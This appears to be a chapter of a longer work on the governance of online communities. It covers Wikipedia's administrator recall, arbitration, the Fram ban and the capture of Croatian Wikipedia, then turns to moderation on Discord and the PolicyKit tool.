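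Editors disagreed about how easy it should be to start a recall. In Wikipedia's 2024 discussion of administrator recall, one supporter argued that 25 separate complaints in a month would be a sign of extraordinarily bad conduct, and that the Arbitration Committee would open a case over far fewer. Others objected to a proposal to keep petitions open for a year. One thought a count slowly rising towards removal would be "insanely stressful" for the administrator.

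Twenty-five people are a small share of the electorate, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly 4,900 editors who met the criteria that Asikin-Garmager and colleagues used to identify potential administrators on English Wikipedia. An administrator who spends years blocking people in bitter political disputes will probably have made 25 enemies, while one who does nothing controversial is safe. The new vote protects administrators who have only a few determined opponents, because they should be able to reach 60%, a lower bar than a newcomer has to clear. The campaign may still be unpleasant enough that some administrators resign first or avoid difficult cases so they don't have to face it.

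Administrators began to lose office this way within weeks. In November 2024, petitions against two of them reached 25 signatures. One resigned, and the other made a new request for adminship, which failed. These cases show that the procedure can remove administrators, but they are too few to show whether it removes the right ones, and the earliest petitions were likely to concern administrators who had been drawing complaints for years.

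### Whether connections affect arbitration

Jimmy Wales created the Arbitration Committee in December 2003 and at first appointed its members himself after advisory elections. It now has fifteen elected members, who can restrict or ban editors, remove administrators' tools and overturn administrators' decisions. The committee rules only on conduct, so if editors quarrel over what an article should say about abortion, it can ban someone for insulting people but cannot settle the dispute itself.

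The committee heard more than 100 cases in some early years but only four new ones in 2017. Its members have attributed the decline partly to their higher standards for accepting a case and to past decisions that now guide editors.

In *Canceling Disputes*, Grisel (2023) asked whether the committee treats well-connected editors more leniently. He collected all 524 cases it decided between February 2004 and July 2020 and ranked the penalties by severity. He measured connections by counting how often each person had edited pages about Wikipedia's own rules and governance. Among the people the committee penalised, those with more of these edits tended to receive lighter penalties, such as a formal reprimand instead of a ban.

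Two exceptions weaken the pattern. People who received only a warning, the lightest penalty, had made few such edits, and Grisel left them out of the comparison. He also excluded people who lost their administrator tools. They had made more than twice as many of these edits as the typical party, but only administrators, who are already well connected, can receive that penalty.

Grisel recognised two possible explanations for the remaining correlation. Well-connected editors may avoid harsh penalties because the committee favours them, or because they know the rules better and commit less serious offences.

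The penalties may also have affected his measure of editors' connections. He took the edit counts from XTools, a site that compiles statistics about Wikipedia accounts. If those counts ran up to the day he collected them, they included edits made after the committee's decisions. Suppose that two editors had each made 1,000 edits to governance pages when the committee judged them in 2008. It banned one and reprimanded the other, who made another 4,000 by 2020. Counts collected in 2020 would make the editor with the lighter penalty look five times as well connected, although both had the same number of edits when the committee judged them.

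Grisel's 28 interviews are better evidence of favouritism than the correlation. Committee members told him that they gave long-standing contributors more leeway, and that it was hard to go against many people pushing for one outcome. Editors described how disputants gather allies before a case, although Wikipedia's rules forbid recruiting people to sway a discussion. One disputant reportedly prepared her faction for months. Anyone may submit a statement at the start of a case, and at least thirty people did in a dispute about drug prices. An accused editor with few friends may be unable to answer so many accusations.

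Grisel concluded that the committee's decisions "cancel" disputes more than they resolve them, by penalising whichever side is easiest to remove. If one editor is quarrelling with ten others, banning the one does less harm to the encyclopedia than banning the ten, whoever started the quarrel. This would be a serious failing in a court, but it is easier to defend in a committee of volunteers whose main task is to let people get on with writing. Even so, the banned editor has not had a hearing on the merits and is not told so.

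Some of Grisel's interviewees had lost cases, and people who lose often blame their opponents' friends. There is also evidence that the committee sometimes acts against organised groups. It heard a case about editors who wrote about Eastern Europe and coordinated through a secret mailing list. Committee members also told Grisel that they did not want to leave misbehaving administrators in office, although the committee often let them continue editing. Bri, Ca and Bayer (2023) called his paper "provocative" in their review for The Signpost, *Canceling disputes as the real function of ArbCom*.

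Connections may also affect which cases the committee accepts. *Conflict and Control* analysed 1,483 proposed cases from 2004 to 2023 and found that acceptance was associated with the standing of the editor who filed the case, measured by role, time on Wikipedia and number of edits. As with Grisel's correlation, experience may explain this. Someone who has watched the committee for ten years knows which disputes it takes and how to present the evidence. Either way, a newcomer with an equally good complaint is at a disadvantage, which seems unfair even if every committee member is impartial.

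A faction that wants to sway the committee has to do so partly in public, where its opponents can read every statement. But this openness also makes complaining harder, because people must accuse an established editor by name on a page that the editor's friends can read and answer. This problem was central to the largest conflict between English Wikipedia and the foundation that hosts it.

### The ban on Fram

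On 10 June 2019 the Wikimedia Foundation banned Fram, an English Wikipedia administrator since 2007, from that edition for a year and removed their administrator tools. Trust and Safety, a team of paid staff that deals with threats and harassment, made the decision. Until then the Foundation had usually left misconduct of this kind to volunteers and reserved its own bans for people it wanted off all its sites permanently. The Foundation did not publish the evidence or name the people who had complained, and Fram could not appeal.

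Fram could still write on other Wikimedia sites and used one to give their side. Fram said that the Foundation had warned them about their conduct towards other editors in 2018 and again in March 2019, and had acted after Fram swore at the Arbitration Committee in a public discussion that May. Fram had a reputation for finding errors and copyright violations in other people's articles, and for being harsh about them. Some editors considered this valuable work, and others thought it amounted to hounding people.

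Administrators and editors revolted against the ban. One administrator unblocked Fram the next day. The Foundation restored the block and took away that administrator's tools for 30 days, but a second administrator then unblocked Fram again. Editors wrote hundreds of thousands of words on a discussion page, and about twenty administrators gave up their tools over the summer. On 30 June the Arbitration Committee objected in an open letter to the Foundation's board that staff had bypassed the volunteers whom the community had elected to handle such cases.

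In early July the Foundation's leaders agreed to let the committee review the ban. Trust and Safety gave the committee a partly redacted file of about 70 pages, and the committee invited editors to send evidence by email. On 21 September it lifted the ban because it did not think the evidence justified it. It also found that Fram's behaviour had fallen below the standard for administrators and declined to restore the tools. Fram then asked the editors for the tools in a new request for adminship, which failed.

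The outcome does not fully vindicate either side. The committee rejected the Foundation's penalty but found fault with Fram's conduct, and the wider community evidently had doubts as well. The committee might have been too severe because Fram had insulted it, or too lenient because it depended for re-election on the editors who had revolted.

### Secret evidence

The Foundation's case for secrecy starts with the risks of complaining in public. Someone who publicly accuses an experienced administrator may face dozens of statements from that administrator's allies, and may have to keep working alongside them for years. Many people would rather leave than complain. A community that accepts only public complaints will therefore receive too few, especially about its most powerful members. The Foundation also argued that it could not pass this case to the Arbitration Committee as it usually would,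 because the committee was one of Fram's targets. That concern was reasonable, since nobody should judge their own cause.

Fram's defenders answered that people cannot rebut an accusation if they do not know what it is. A complaint may rest on a misunderstanding that the accused could easily clear up, or it may come from someone with a grudge. Other editors also cannot learn from a secret case, since they cannot tell which conduct was unacceptable. Some defenders pointed out that the ban covered a single site for a single year. They questioned why the Foundation let Fram keep editing everywhere else if Fram was dangerous enough to justify withholding the evidence.

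The objection about learning from the case is hard to answer, because the Foundation could have described the type of conduct without identifying anyone. Giving the accused a chance to rebut the complaint is more difficult, because in a small circle of editors even a short summary of an incident may reveal who complained. The committee's review was a compromise that let someone other than the original decision-maker see most of the evidence without making it public. This gives the accused an independent appeal while protecting complainants, but the accused still has to trust the reviewers. It works better when the reviewers are not themselves involved, but English Wikipedia had no other reviewers available.

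Fram's defenders won a review within a month, whereas Reddit's moderators got very little from their much larger protest in 2023. The Foundation had less to lose by giving way, since none of its plans to earn money depended on the ban. It also needed experienced administrators, who were already scarce, and could not easily appoint replacements whom English Wikipedia's editors would accept.

### The Universal Code of Conduct

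In May 2020 the Foundation's board called for a Universal Code of Conduct, a set of minimum standards for every Wikimedia project, and it approved the text the following winter. The Fram case was one reason, since it had shown how little agreement there was on what the Foundation could punish and who should decide. A long consultation on the future of the Wikimedia projects had also recommended a code, and some language editions had few rules of their own about harassment.

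The code prohibits harassment, threats and abuse of power. Administrators and Foundation staff must not use their position to intimidate people. Under the code, people with long experience and many connections should also take special care, because a hostile remark from them can do more harm. This addresses part of what Grisel's interviewees complained about, but a rule against using one's influence is hard to enforce when friends act on a person's behalf without being told to.

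Volunteers had more say over how the code is enforced than they had over the ban on Fram. The board sent an earlier version of the enforcement guidelines back for revision, and in early 2023 about three quarters of those who voted supported the revised version. Under the guidelines, local administrators and arbitration committees still handle most cases. A committee of volunteers from across the projects, first elected in 2024, can step in where a community persistently fails to enforce the code. No such committee existed when a faction controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia.

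## The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia. They blocked editors who disagreed with them and slanted articles on history and politics towards the views of the Croatian far right. In June 2021 an outside expert hired by the Wikimedia Foundation to investigate concluded that the group had captured the project. Capture means that a faction controls a community's rule-making and enforcement and uses them for its own ends. It is worse than entrenchment, which need not involve abuse.

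It is uncertain when the takeover began. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article for The Signpost, reports that Wikipedia editors had complained about the administrators since about 2007 and journalists since 2010. A Croatian newspaper columnist thought the takeover began in 2009. It ended around November 2020, when volunteers held a public discussion and then banned the group's leader, an administrator with the username Kubura, from every Wikimedia project. Other members of the group lost their powers at about the same time, though some kept them until March 2021.

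### How a few people came to run it

The fullest account from participants is in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, for which Kharazian, Starbird and Hill interviewed 15 people between April and October 2022. Their interviewees traced the trouble to a change of generation, when Croatian Wikipedia's founding editors became much less active between 2005 and 2007 and a second generation of administrators took over. A longtime editor said that the leader of this second generation wanted to "rule Wikipedia". For a while the leader was practically the only active bureaucrat, a role with the power to appoint and remove administrators, so anyone who wanted to become an administrator needed the leader's favour.

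Another administrator attracted a "personality cult", according to an interviewed steward, one of the volunteers elected to hold powers across all the language editions. The steward said that the administrator set up private channels on Discord and Telegram and brought in friendly administrators. The group settled its differences in these channels, then presented a single position on the wiki. Administrators sometimes have good reason to talk privately, for instance when collecting evidence of misconduct. But this group was making decisions about the whole project in private, so other editors could not change the result by arguing on the public pages.

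The group also put allies in positions from which others could have exposed it. A checkuser is a volunteer who can see technical data about accounts, including their internet addresses, and use it to work out whether one person runs several accounts. According to the steward, the administrator with the private channels installed two friendly checkusers, and one of them later fabricated data to rebut accusations of misconduct.

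With its own checkusers in place, the group could rig elections at little risk. A few extra votes could matter, since only about 150 people a month made more than five edits on Croatian Wikipedia in 2014. Kubura turned out to have used about eighty duplicate accounts. If 25 genuine editors vote on whether to dismiss an administrator and 15 are in favour, someone with six duplicate accounts can turn a 15 to 10 vote for dismissal into a 16 to 15 vote against it. An editor who suspects the six accounts has to ask a checkuser to investigate, and the checkusers are the administrator's friends. The group can also use the accounts to elect more of its friends.

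Administrators blocked critics freely. One editor recalled that an administrator had cited a policy against hate speech when blocking somebody for pointing out the site's far-right bias. Another said administrators watched for new edits on progressive subjects, especially LGBT ones, and repeatedly deleted them over points of language or style. In these cases the administrators could name a rule, but they applied it selectively. Croatian Wikipedia had no adopted policy on when an administrator could block someone, and its page about administrators gave no procedure for removing them. An editor who compared the administrators to "medieval lords" said the only thing they feared was an objection from another administrator.

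### The Jasenovac article

The Ustaše, a Croatian fascist movement, ruled a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945 and massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. It ran a camp at Jasenovac, which Kharazian and colleagues describe as the third largest concentration camp in Europe during the war. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp".

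The phrase was misleading but not entirely false, which made it easier to defend. The historian Hrvoje Klasić told journalists in 2018 that Jasenovac had partly been a labour camp, but that describing it only as one used the language of Ustaše propaganda. The article also gave equal weight to academic estimates of the number of victims and to much lower estimates by known deniers. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to weigh sources by their reliability, but many of the article's references were to right-wing media and private blogs. A hurried reader may still mistake two sourced figures for the neutrality that Wikipedia requires.

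Most of Croatian Wikipedia was probably neutral. In 2011 Kubelka and Šoštarić had 24 specialists compare 250 of its articles with their counterparts in the Croatian national encyclopedia. The specialists judged 91% of the Wikipedia articles to be neutral, compared with 98% of the national encyclopedia's. That was early in the takeover, and a later test might have found fewer neutral articles. But a random sample of articles is a poor way to detect a political faction, because the faction has little reason to interfere with articles about algebra or beetles.

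### Why it lasted so long

The problem was public knowledge for years. In September 2013 the Croatian daily *Jutarnji list* put it on the front page, and two days later the education minister advised pupils and students to use other sources, including the English Wikipedia. The Daily Dot (2013) told English-speaking readers that right-wing extremists had reportedly taken over the site. Over the years, editors also opened at least three discussions about their complaints on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers discuss matters that concern several Wikimedia projects. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in 2013 that such complaints were "nothing new".

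The complaints failed mainly because nobody outside Croatian Wikipedia was both able and willing to overrule its administrators. Each language edition writes and enforces its own policies and chooses its own officeholders, and the Foundation's staff rarely intervene. Their restraint is reasonable, since an American employee who cannot read Croatian should hesitate to settle a dispute about Croatian history. But this autonomy depends on members being able to correct their own officeholders, and on Croatian Wikipedia the officeholders controlled the means of doing so.

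Many critics left instead. Several interviewees told Kharazian and colleagues that a sizeable share of editors had stopped contributing because the atmosphere was hostile. This fits Hirschman's theory well, because each critic who left made the next vote easier for the group to win.

The discussion that led to the ban in 2020 dealt with duplicate accounts as well as disinformation. This may be why it succeeded where earlier complaints had not. A volunteer from another country may be unable to judge an article about the Ustaše but can understand evidence that one person has been voting from several accounts.

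The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* credits the Foundation with banning Kubura, but volunteers imposed the ban. They were already discussing it in November 2020, when the Foundation began to plan its inquiry. Its expert started work in February 2021, and the Foundation published his report that June, seven months after the ban. By then, volunteers had done most of the work of ending the takeover that the report documented.

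The expert, whom the Foundation described as a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian, remained anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment. He thought the group consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". He also criticised the wider system, because discussions on Meta-Wiki had evidently failed to solve the problem and editors had no adequate alternative. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of Trust and Safety, conceded to Smallbones that it "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks".

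One of these risks came from having several Wikipedias for people who can understand one another. The Serbo-Croatian edition dates from January 2002, and separate Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian editions followed within about a year. The expert argued that the split let editors sort themselves by point of view, often along party lines, so each edition lost the disagreements that normally improve articles. He recommended that Croatian Wikipedia rebuild its local governance and choose administrators jointly with the related editions, and that all of them consider reuniting.

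### Recovery since 2020

Croatian Wikipedia improved after the removals, but writing new rules was slow. By June 2021 editors were rewriting articles and some of those who had left were returning, but the expert warned that banned administrators might use new accounts to regain control. The new administrators had added basic rules on their own conduct by July 2022, but a policy on blocking was still a proposal that October, almost two years after the ban. One of the new administrators said that they spent so much time dealing with vandalism that they had little left for writing rules.

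An editor interviewed in 2022 said "you can actually work now on Croatian Wikipedia". He had written an article about minority languages in Croatia and found the new administrators welcoming. He thought this would have been impossible under the old ones.

The number of people making at least five edits a month rose above 200 between 2020 and early 2022, but by July 2024 it had fallen to about 135, roughly the level of 2014, in the middle of the takeover. July may be a quiet month, and many Wikipedias struggle to keep editors, so the decline does not mean that the faction's influence has returned. But the community left to guard against another takeover attempt is small. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) reviewed the Croatian affair in April 2026 in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* and mentioned no recapture.

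### Why Serbian Wikipedia did not fall

The split between editions cannot fully explain the takeover, because Serbian Wikipedia came out of the same split and no faction took it over in the same period. The Serbian edition launched on the same day as the Croatian one, uses the same software and covers the same bitterly disputed history. Kharazian and colleagues compared the two and proposed that three conditions together had made the takeover possible.

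The first is how valuable the edition is as a target. A nationalist faction gains most from an edition with many readers and a community that national stories appeal to. Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia both met this condition, and each had readers on about four million devices a month.

The second is closed access to office. On Croatian Wikipedia, people became administrators through personal ties to those already in charge. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia said he had at first intended to make people administrators after they had stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrats after two. A faction could have exploited this by signing up its own members and waiting, but the founder wanted to attract newcomers and keep them active, and he succeeded in bringing in many people who weren't indebted to any one patron.

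The third condition is that individuals govern at their own discretion instead of by formal rules. Serbian Wikipedia, by contrast, had written rules for when administrators could block people and how editors could remove an administrator. Only editors with an account at least three months old and a certain number of recent edits could vote on a removal, which makes it harder to win with duplicate accounts. Editors had also helped set up a nonprofit, Wikimedia Serbia. It does not control the articles, but it runs outreach projects that bring in new people and make a takeover more likely to attract attention.

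The researchers combined the second and third conditions in a two-by-two model, which for valuable targets looks like this:

| | Access to office is closed | Access to office is open |
|---|---|---|
| **Written rules limit administrators** | Medium risk | Low risk (Serbian Wikipedia) |
| **Personal ties decide** | Highest risk (Croatian Wikipedia) | Medium risk |

They drew the same four boxes for editions that are less valuable targets, where they expected less risk because few people would bother trying to take them over.

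### Testing the explanation

The model is plausible, but two cases provide very little evidence for it. Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia differ in both access to office and written rules, so comparing them cannot show which mattered more or whether either would have been enough. That would require examining editions in the table's two medium-risk boxes, and the researchers placed none there.

Closed access and personal rule may be results of the takeover as well as causes, because people who want to control a wiki will keep rivals out of office and avoid writing rules that limit themselves. The researchers examined a version of the Croatian page about administrators from June 2021, after the group had lost power, so it cannot show what the rules were like before the group gained power.

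The argument about the early years depends on people's memories of events more than fifteen years old. Five of the 15 interviewees mainly edited Croatian Wikipedia, and only two of those had been there since 2005 or earlier. Much of the account of how the two editions diverged comes from the Serbian founder, who may be right but is not disinterested, since he was describing the success of his own approach and the failure of his neighbours'.

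The interviewees also mostly agreed that capture was a threat. The researchers contacted two former administrators who reportedly played key parts in the takeover, but neither replied. None of the researchers spoke the language fluently, so they conducted the interviews in English and used machine translation to read discussions on both wikis. The themes in those discussions matched the interviews, which gives the account some independent support, although many of the discussions were arguments in the same disputes.

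A simpler explanation for Croatian Wikipedia having fewer editors than Serbian Wikipedia is that fewer people speak Croatian. About 4.9 million people speak it as their first language, compared with 7.3 million for Serbian. From 2016 until the study, Croatian Wikipedia averaged 181 active editors a month and Serbian Wikipedia 318. If Croatian speakers had edited at the Serbian rate, Croatian Wikipedia would have had about 213, so the difference in speakers accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap. The remaining shortfall of 32 editors is consistent with the claim that administrators drove people away, though the averages include some years after the takeover ended.

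A larger community is harder to capture because a faction needs more votes to win and more people may notice what it is doing. Size might therefore explain part of what the researchers attribute to openness and rules, but not all of it. The Bosnian edition averaged 44 active editors and the Serbo-Croatian edition 40, so a faction would have needed far fewer people to control either, yet neither seems to have suffered a comparable takeover.

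Kharazian and colleagues say this is because the two smaller editions were less valuable targets. Bosnian Wikipedia has a national community but a small audience, with readers on about a million devices a month. The researchers attribute the Serbo-Croatian edition's lower value to both its audience and its lack of a national identity. The lack of a national identity is the better explanation. One editor called the edition "invisible" to most Croatian internet users, but it reached about two million devices a month, half as many as the Croatian edition. Interviewees described it as a home for "outcasts" and refugees from the quarrels elsewhere, and as by far the least contentious of the four.

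This makes the theory rather hard to refute. If a closed and informal edition avoids capture, defenders of the theory can say that no faction wanted to control it, and there is no agreed measure of how much a faction wants control. A better test would rate many language editions on all three conditions in advance and then track which ones were captured.

### The Serbian bans of 2026

Serbian Wikipedia, which the researchers had classified as low-risk, may now be undergoing a similar test. On 30 March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six of its administrators and most active editors from all Wikimedia projects. Three other administrators then resigned. By late April, the edition had ten active administrators for more than 704,000 articles, according to Bluerasberry and colleagues.

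The Foundation gave no public reasons for the bans, which followed reports of nationalist bias on Serbian Wikipedia. In 2024 the Serbian magazine *Vreme* criticised the site's articles on the Yugoslav wars and the war crimes committed in them, and in 2025 another magazine, *Radar*, found pro-government language in the site's coverage of anti-corruption protests. The expert who investigated Croatian Wikipedia had also thought the Serbian edition was susceptible to such bias.

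Capture requires control of the rules and their enforcement, so biased articles alone do not show it. An experienced Serbian editor told The Signpost anonymously that the six had no apparent connection and did not seem to act as a political group. According to the editor, some supported the government, some opposed it, and others had mostly avoided politics. If this is accurate, the Serbian case differs greatly from the Croatian one, but it is one person's account, and The Signpost said it could not investigate further.

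The bans therefore cast doubt on the comparison but do not refute it. The four interviewees from Serbian Wikipedia may have overlooked problems in a project they helped build. Conditions may also have worsened since 2022. Either way, the edition's early openness has not prevented a shortage of administrators.

The Foundation also acted differently than it had in Croatia, where critics had argued their case publicly for years before anyone was banned. This time it acted without a public warning, much as it had with Fram, and Serbian editors protested in an open letter. Konieczny, who had earlier studied English Wikipedia, called the lack of an explanation worrying. One person replied that the Croatian report had come out about seven months after Kubura's ban, and thought people could wait as long for this one. The same wait would end around the end of October 2026.

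### Complaints about other editions

Editors have made similar accusations about other language editions. In a Meta-Wiki discussion titled "Do something about azwiki", they complained that a few people ran the Azerbaijani Wikipedia through private WhatsApp and Facebook groups, misused blocks and used duplicate accounts. They also alleged systematic historical revisionism, particularly in articles about the Armenian genocide. The discussion closed in July 2019 with the removal of one administrator, and a steward acknowledged that the edition's problems needed deeper attention.

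The complaints about Azerbaijani Wikipedia closely resemble what happened at Croatian Wikipedia, down to the use of private channels and an article about mass killing in the national past. The resemblance suggests that the Croatian takeover did not depend on anything peculiar to the former Yugoslavia, and that removing one administrator is a weak remedy if a group of friends remains in charge. But the complaints came from participants in a dispute, and the Azerbaijani edition has not had an inquiry like the one into Croatian Wikipedia.

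Reports from the Japanese edition describe historical revisionism and governance problems similar to those on Croatian Wikipedia. They are a reason not to rely on size as protection, since Japanese has over 100 million speakers and its Wikipedia is one of the largest. Even a large encyclopedia can have only a few editors working on a given period of history, and they may be able to control the articles they care about. Because the reports vary in detail, they are better evidence that a large edition can have these problems than that a faction controls the Japanese one.

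The Chinese-language edition may have faced a different kind of threat. In September 2021 the Foundation banned several of the edition's administrators after an internal investigation into what it called "infiltration concerns". Later press reports alleged that they had promoted a pro-Beijing viewpoint, meddled in administrator elections and harassed other volunteers, including one case of physical assault. Written rules and open elections may be enough to stop a clique of amateurs, but they offer less protection to editors who fear violence or the police.

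Kharazian and colleagues also mention complaints about the Chechen and Hindi editions. There are more than 300 Wikipedias, so a handful of cases would make capture rare. But the true number may be higher, because people are most likely to hear about capture where some editors can complain in English and are not too frightened to do so.

### Madison's theory and the two editions

Croatian Wikipedia largely supports Madison's fear of small societies. A few friends could agree on their plans in a private chat and rule on complaints about themselves. As Madison would have expected, others in the community could not remove them for years, and help eventually came from the larger community it belonged to.

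The group seems to have been a minority that used duplicate accounts and friendly checkusers to overcome the vote, which he had thought would protect a community against a minority faction. Written rules can restrain administrators only if somebody else can enforce them. A recall procedure like the one on English Wikipedia would not have helped much, since the group could have blocked the people who signed a petition.

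Serbian Wikipedia is the counterexample, at least until 2022. It too was a small community with strong nationalist feelings and no outside protector, but it apparently resisted capture through its own rules and mix of members. One editor described the members as split "50-50" between liberals and right-wingers. The rival parties seem to have kept each other in check, as Madison expected of a large society, though Serbian Wikipedia had only a few hundred editors.

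The expert's proposal to reunite the editions follows the same reasoning as Madison's case for a large union. In a single encyclopedia, Croatian nationalists would have to reach agreement with Serbian ones, and with people who disliked both. The Serbo-Croatian edition is already such an encyclopedia, and it is the calmest of the four. But most people in the region prefer to write for their own national editions, and an editor who has contributed to all four said that nobody calls their language Serbo-Croatian. The editions were still separate in 2026.

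## Discord servers and the power of the owner

The administrators who took over Croatian Wikipedia had to leave the wiki to talk in private, and some of their private channels were on Discord. Anyone who runs a Discord server can create a private channel within it.

A server's owner creates roles, ranks them and attaches permissions to each, such as deleting messages or banning people. Members with permission to ban can ban only people whose highest role ranks below their own. The owner can change this ranking at any time, unlike the order of seniority on Reddit. Nobody in the server can remove the owner, who can hand the server to someone else or delete it along with everything its members have written.

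Channels can be open to every member or only to certain roles. Baguely (2026) describes "hard" gates, which open only to people whom moderators have marked as trusted. Moderators use these gates to keep troublemakers out and to let trusted members into channels on sensitive subjects. Kim, Klein-Balajee and colleagues explain in *A Party That Never Stops* (2026) that roles are also visible, because a member's highest role sets the colour of their name. Members can therefore see who holds power, but most cannot open the audit log to see how those people have used it.

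Much of the enforcement goes through bots, which are accounts that software controls. A bot holds a role and can do whatever that role permits. If a moderator bans someone by typing a command to a bot, the audit log may show only the bot, unless the bot's programmer made it record who gave the command.

Suppose a moderator bans a woman from a video game's Discord server after a quarrel. She loses access to the conversation that got her banned, whereas she could still read the forum on Reddit, or every page and log on Wikipedia. She cannot check the wording of the rule or look for other people who said the same thing and stayed. Discord does not send her the reason, so she learns it only if a moderator or a bot tells her. The moderator may also have deleted her recent messages as part of the ban. Unless she took screenshots, she has to appeal from memory to people who may still have the record.

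### Implicit feudalism

In *Governable Spaces* (2024), Nathan Schneider calls arrangements like this "implicit feudalism", a metaphor for a site divided into communities, each under a ruler its members cannot replace.

His argument starts with the bulletin boards of the late 1970s and 1980s. A board usually ran on a computer in its operator's home, and the operator could face legal trouble over what visitors posted, so it was reasonable for the operator to have the last word. Later software kept this arrangement after these reasons no longer applied. People don't run Discord "servers" on computers in their homes, and since 1996 American law has protected platforms from most liability for their users' posts.

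Schneider thinks companies kept the old design partly because it gave them free labour. In the early 1990s America Online gave volunteer moderators cheaper access, and the US Department of Labor later examined whether this was underpaid work. Since then, he argues, platforms have rewarded moderators with power over their communities instead.

A founder starts with every permission, and the software provides no elections or juries, so a community that wants one has to improvise it. Schneider, who ran an email group of 500 people, found he could organise a vote, but the software didn't define what counted as a decision or make him carry it out. Discord now has polls, but they have the same weakness because the result changes nothing until someone with the right permissions acts on it.

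Schneider distinguishes "affective voice", the freedom to complain, from "effective voice", the power to bring about a binding change. Online communities offer plenty of affective voice but very little effective voice, and he thinks their members stop expecting anything else. He also suggests that these lowered expectations have weakened democracy offline.

Schneider is largely right about the software, but it does not determine how a community governs itself. Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia used the same program, and a clique took over only the Croatian one. Schneider himself discusses Python, a programming language whose founder led its development for almost thirty years. When the founder resigned in 2018, the developers replaced him with an elected council of five. The transition was easier because they already had a trusted procedure for proposing changes.

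Rule by the founder may also suit a new community. Schneider cites a study of servers for the game Minecraft. Half of the servers lasted no more than eight weeks, and most operators never attracted a single committed member, so elections would have been a waste of time for most of them. The default of founder rule makes less sense once thousands of people have joined, but Discord does not require the owner to change it.

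The claim about habit is harder to assess. People may accept an owner's control because they have forgotten the alternatives, or because they don't care enough about a game chat to hold elections. Schneider does not measure which is more common, and his claim about democracy offline is even more speculative.

### Elections and juries on Discord

Some servers elect their moderators. Under one server's draft election rules, candidates are nominated, given time to accept or decline, and then put to a vote. Only members with a "Helpful User" role can stand, and only existing moderators can vote, so the whole team chooses a new colleague instead of leaving the choice to one person. It is unknown how many servers hold elections, or how many let all their members take part.

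Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein (2020) built the software PolicyKit to supply the missing procedures. An administrator connects it to a community on Discord, Reddit or the workplace chat service Slack. Members can then write policies, short programs that define who must agree before something happens.

One example policy for PolicyKit, written for Slack, requires a jury to approve any new channel name. When someone renames a channel, PolicyKit reverses the change and starts a discussion among three randomly chosen members. If two of them vote in favour within two days, it renames the channel; otherwise the proposal fails.

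Even a popular proposal could fail under this policy. Suppose all three jurors support the new name, but each has a 70% chance of voting in time. The probability that at least two of them vote is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or about 78%, so more than a fifth of such proposals would fail because too few jurors voted in time. A server could use a larger jury or a longer deadline, but then more people would have to spend time on each decision.

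PolicyKit also lets members vote on the policies themselves, which Ostrom would have called a constitutional choice. Each community starts with a single policy, which requires a majority to approve any change to how the community governs itself. Every member can read the policies and a log of past decisions.

PolicyKit's main weakness is that administrators can disconnect it whenever they like, so an owner who dislikes an election result can cancel it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this, and pointed out that administrators can ignore rules or delete a community anyway. PolicyKit may still restrain an owner a little, because disconnecting it after losing a vote would obviously break a promise.

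Writing a policy also requires programming, which favours members who can code. (Botender, a later tool, lets communities design AI bots without code.) The researchers showed that software could run elections and juries, but they left field studies with real communities to future work and did not know whether members would keep voting after the novelty wore off.

### Teenage moderators

Yoon, Zhang and Seering (2025), in *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us*, interviewed 11 moderators aged 13 to 17 and two young adults who had mentored teenage moderators. Each teenager helped run at least one server with more than 1,000 members, and a few servers had about 200,000.

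The teenagers said more about applying rules than about writing them. They preferred to explain an offence rather than just punish it, and one of the mentors thought a good moderator should know when to "bend the rules". A moderator of a Minecraft server gave each side of a quarrel a private channel to explain itself, tried not to take sides, and later checked that the offender still felt welcome. Another moderator, in the United Arab Emirates, often explained to members that a remark that seemed rude in their culture had been well meant. A third had started using the same methods to calm arguments with friends offline.

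Private hearings let people answer an accusation, a chance many banned Reddit users don't get. But the same moderators hold the hearing and make the decision, and other members cannot tell whether the moderators treat similar cases alike.

The interviews give Schneider's claim about habit mixed support. Most of the teenagers disliked the idea of moderators as dictators or police, so they had noticed how much power moderators have. One had joined servers where the staff abused their power, and he responded by running his own server better, with a team he chose and thought reflected its members. The teenagers described choosing new moderators through applications, interviews and trial periods, much as an employer would.

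A tutoring server with about 57,000 members came closer to an ordinary association. Its founder, a high school student, had registered it as a nonprofit in the United States, and members could earn volunteer hours on the server. One moderator had moved between several staff positions in a short time. Such rotation spreads experience and may stop people from treating a post as their own, but the staff still gave out the positions. American nonprofits also need a board of directors, which gives the founder duties that Discord does not impose. If the board and the server's owner disagreed, however, the owner would still control the server on Discord.

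About three quarters of the people interviewed had moderated an official server, one that a business such as a game studio or a music agency endorses. The business could attract members with prizes and news, but it could also be difficult to work with. On one server, the game's developers spoke only to the most senior moderators, and the rest of the team had no warning of a major update. The moderator who described this thought the volunteers deserved more recognition but did not feel entitled to ask for it. A music agency invited a 16-year-old to moderate and almost withdrew the offer when it learned their age.

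The teenagers had unusually good support from Discord. Yoon and colleagues recruited them from a mentoring programme that the company ran for moderators who had passed an exam and a selective application. The teenagers valued the programme's access to staff, and most of all the advice of other moderators. One participant had tried to give the company feedback through a more widely available channel and "just gave up".

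These interviews probably show teenage moderation at its best. The researchers did not interview members the teenagers had banned. They also required a parent's consent for the first nine interviews, which deterred many teenagers who had not told their parents they moderated.

Even this group had serious difficulties. One moderator's grades fell because he spent so much time on Discord, and another opened a gory video while checking posts. In one server, members turned on the young owner, who then threatened self-harm, and the moderators could resolve the situation only by contacting the owner's parent. When one account holds all the power, the community depends on the wellbeing of the account's owner, who may be a child.

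### Voice channels

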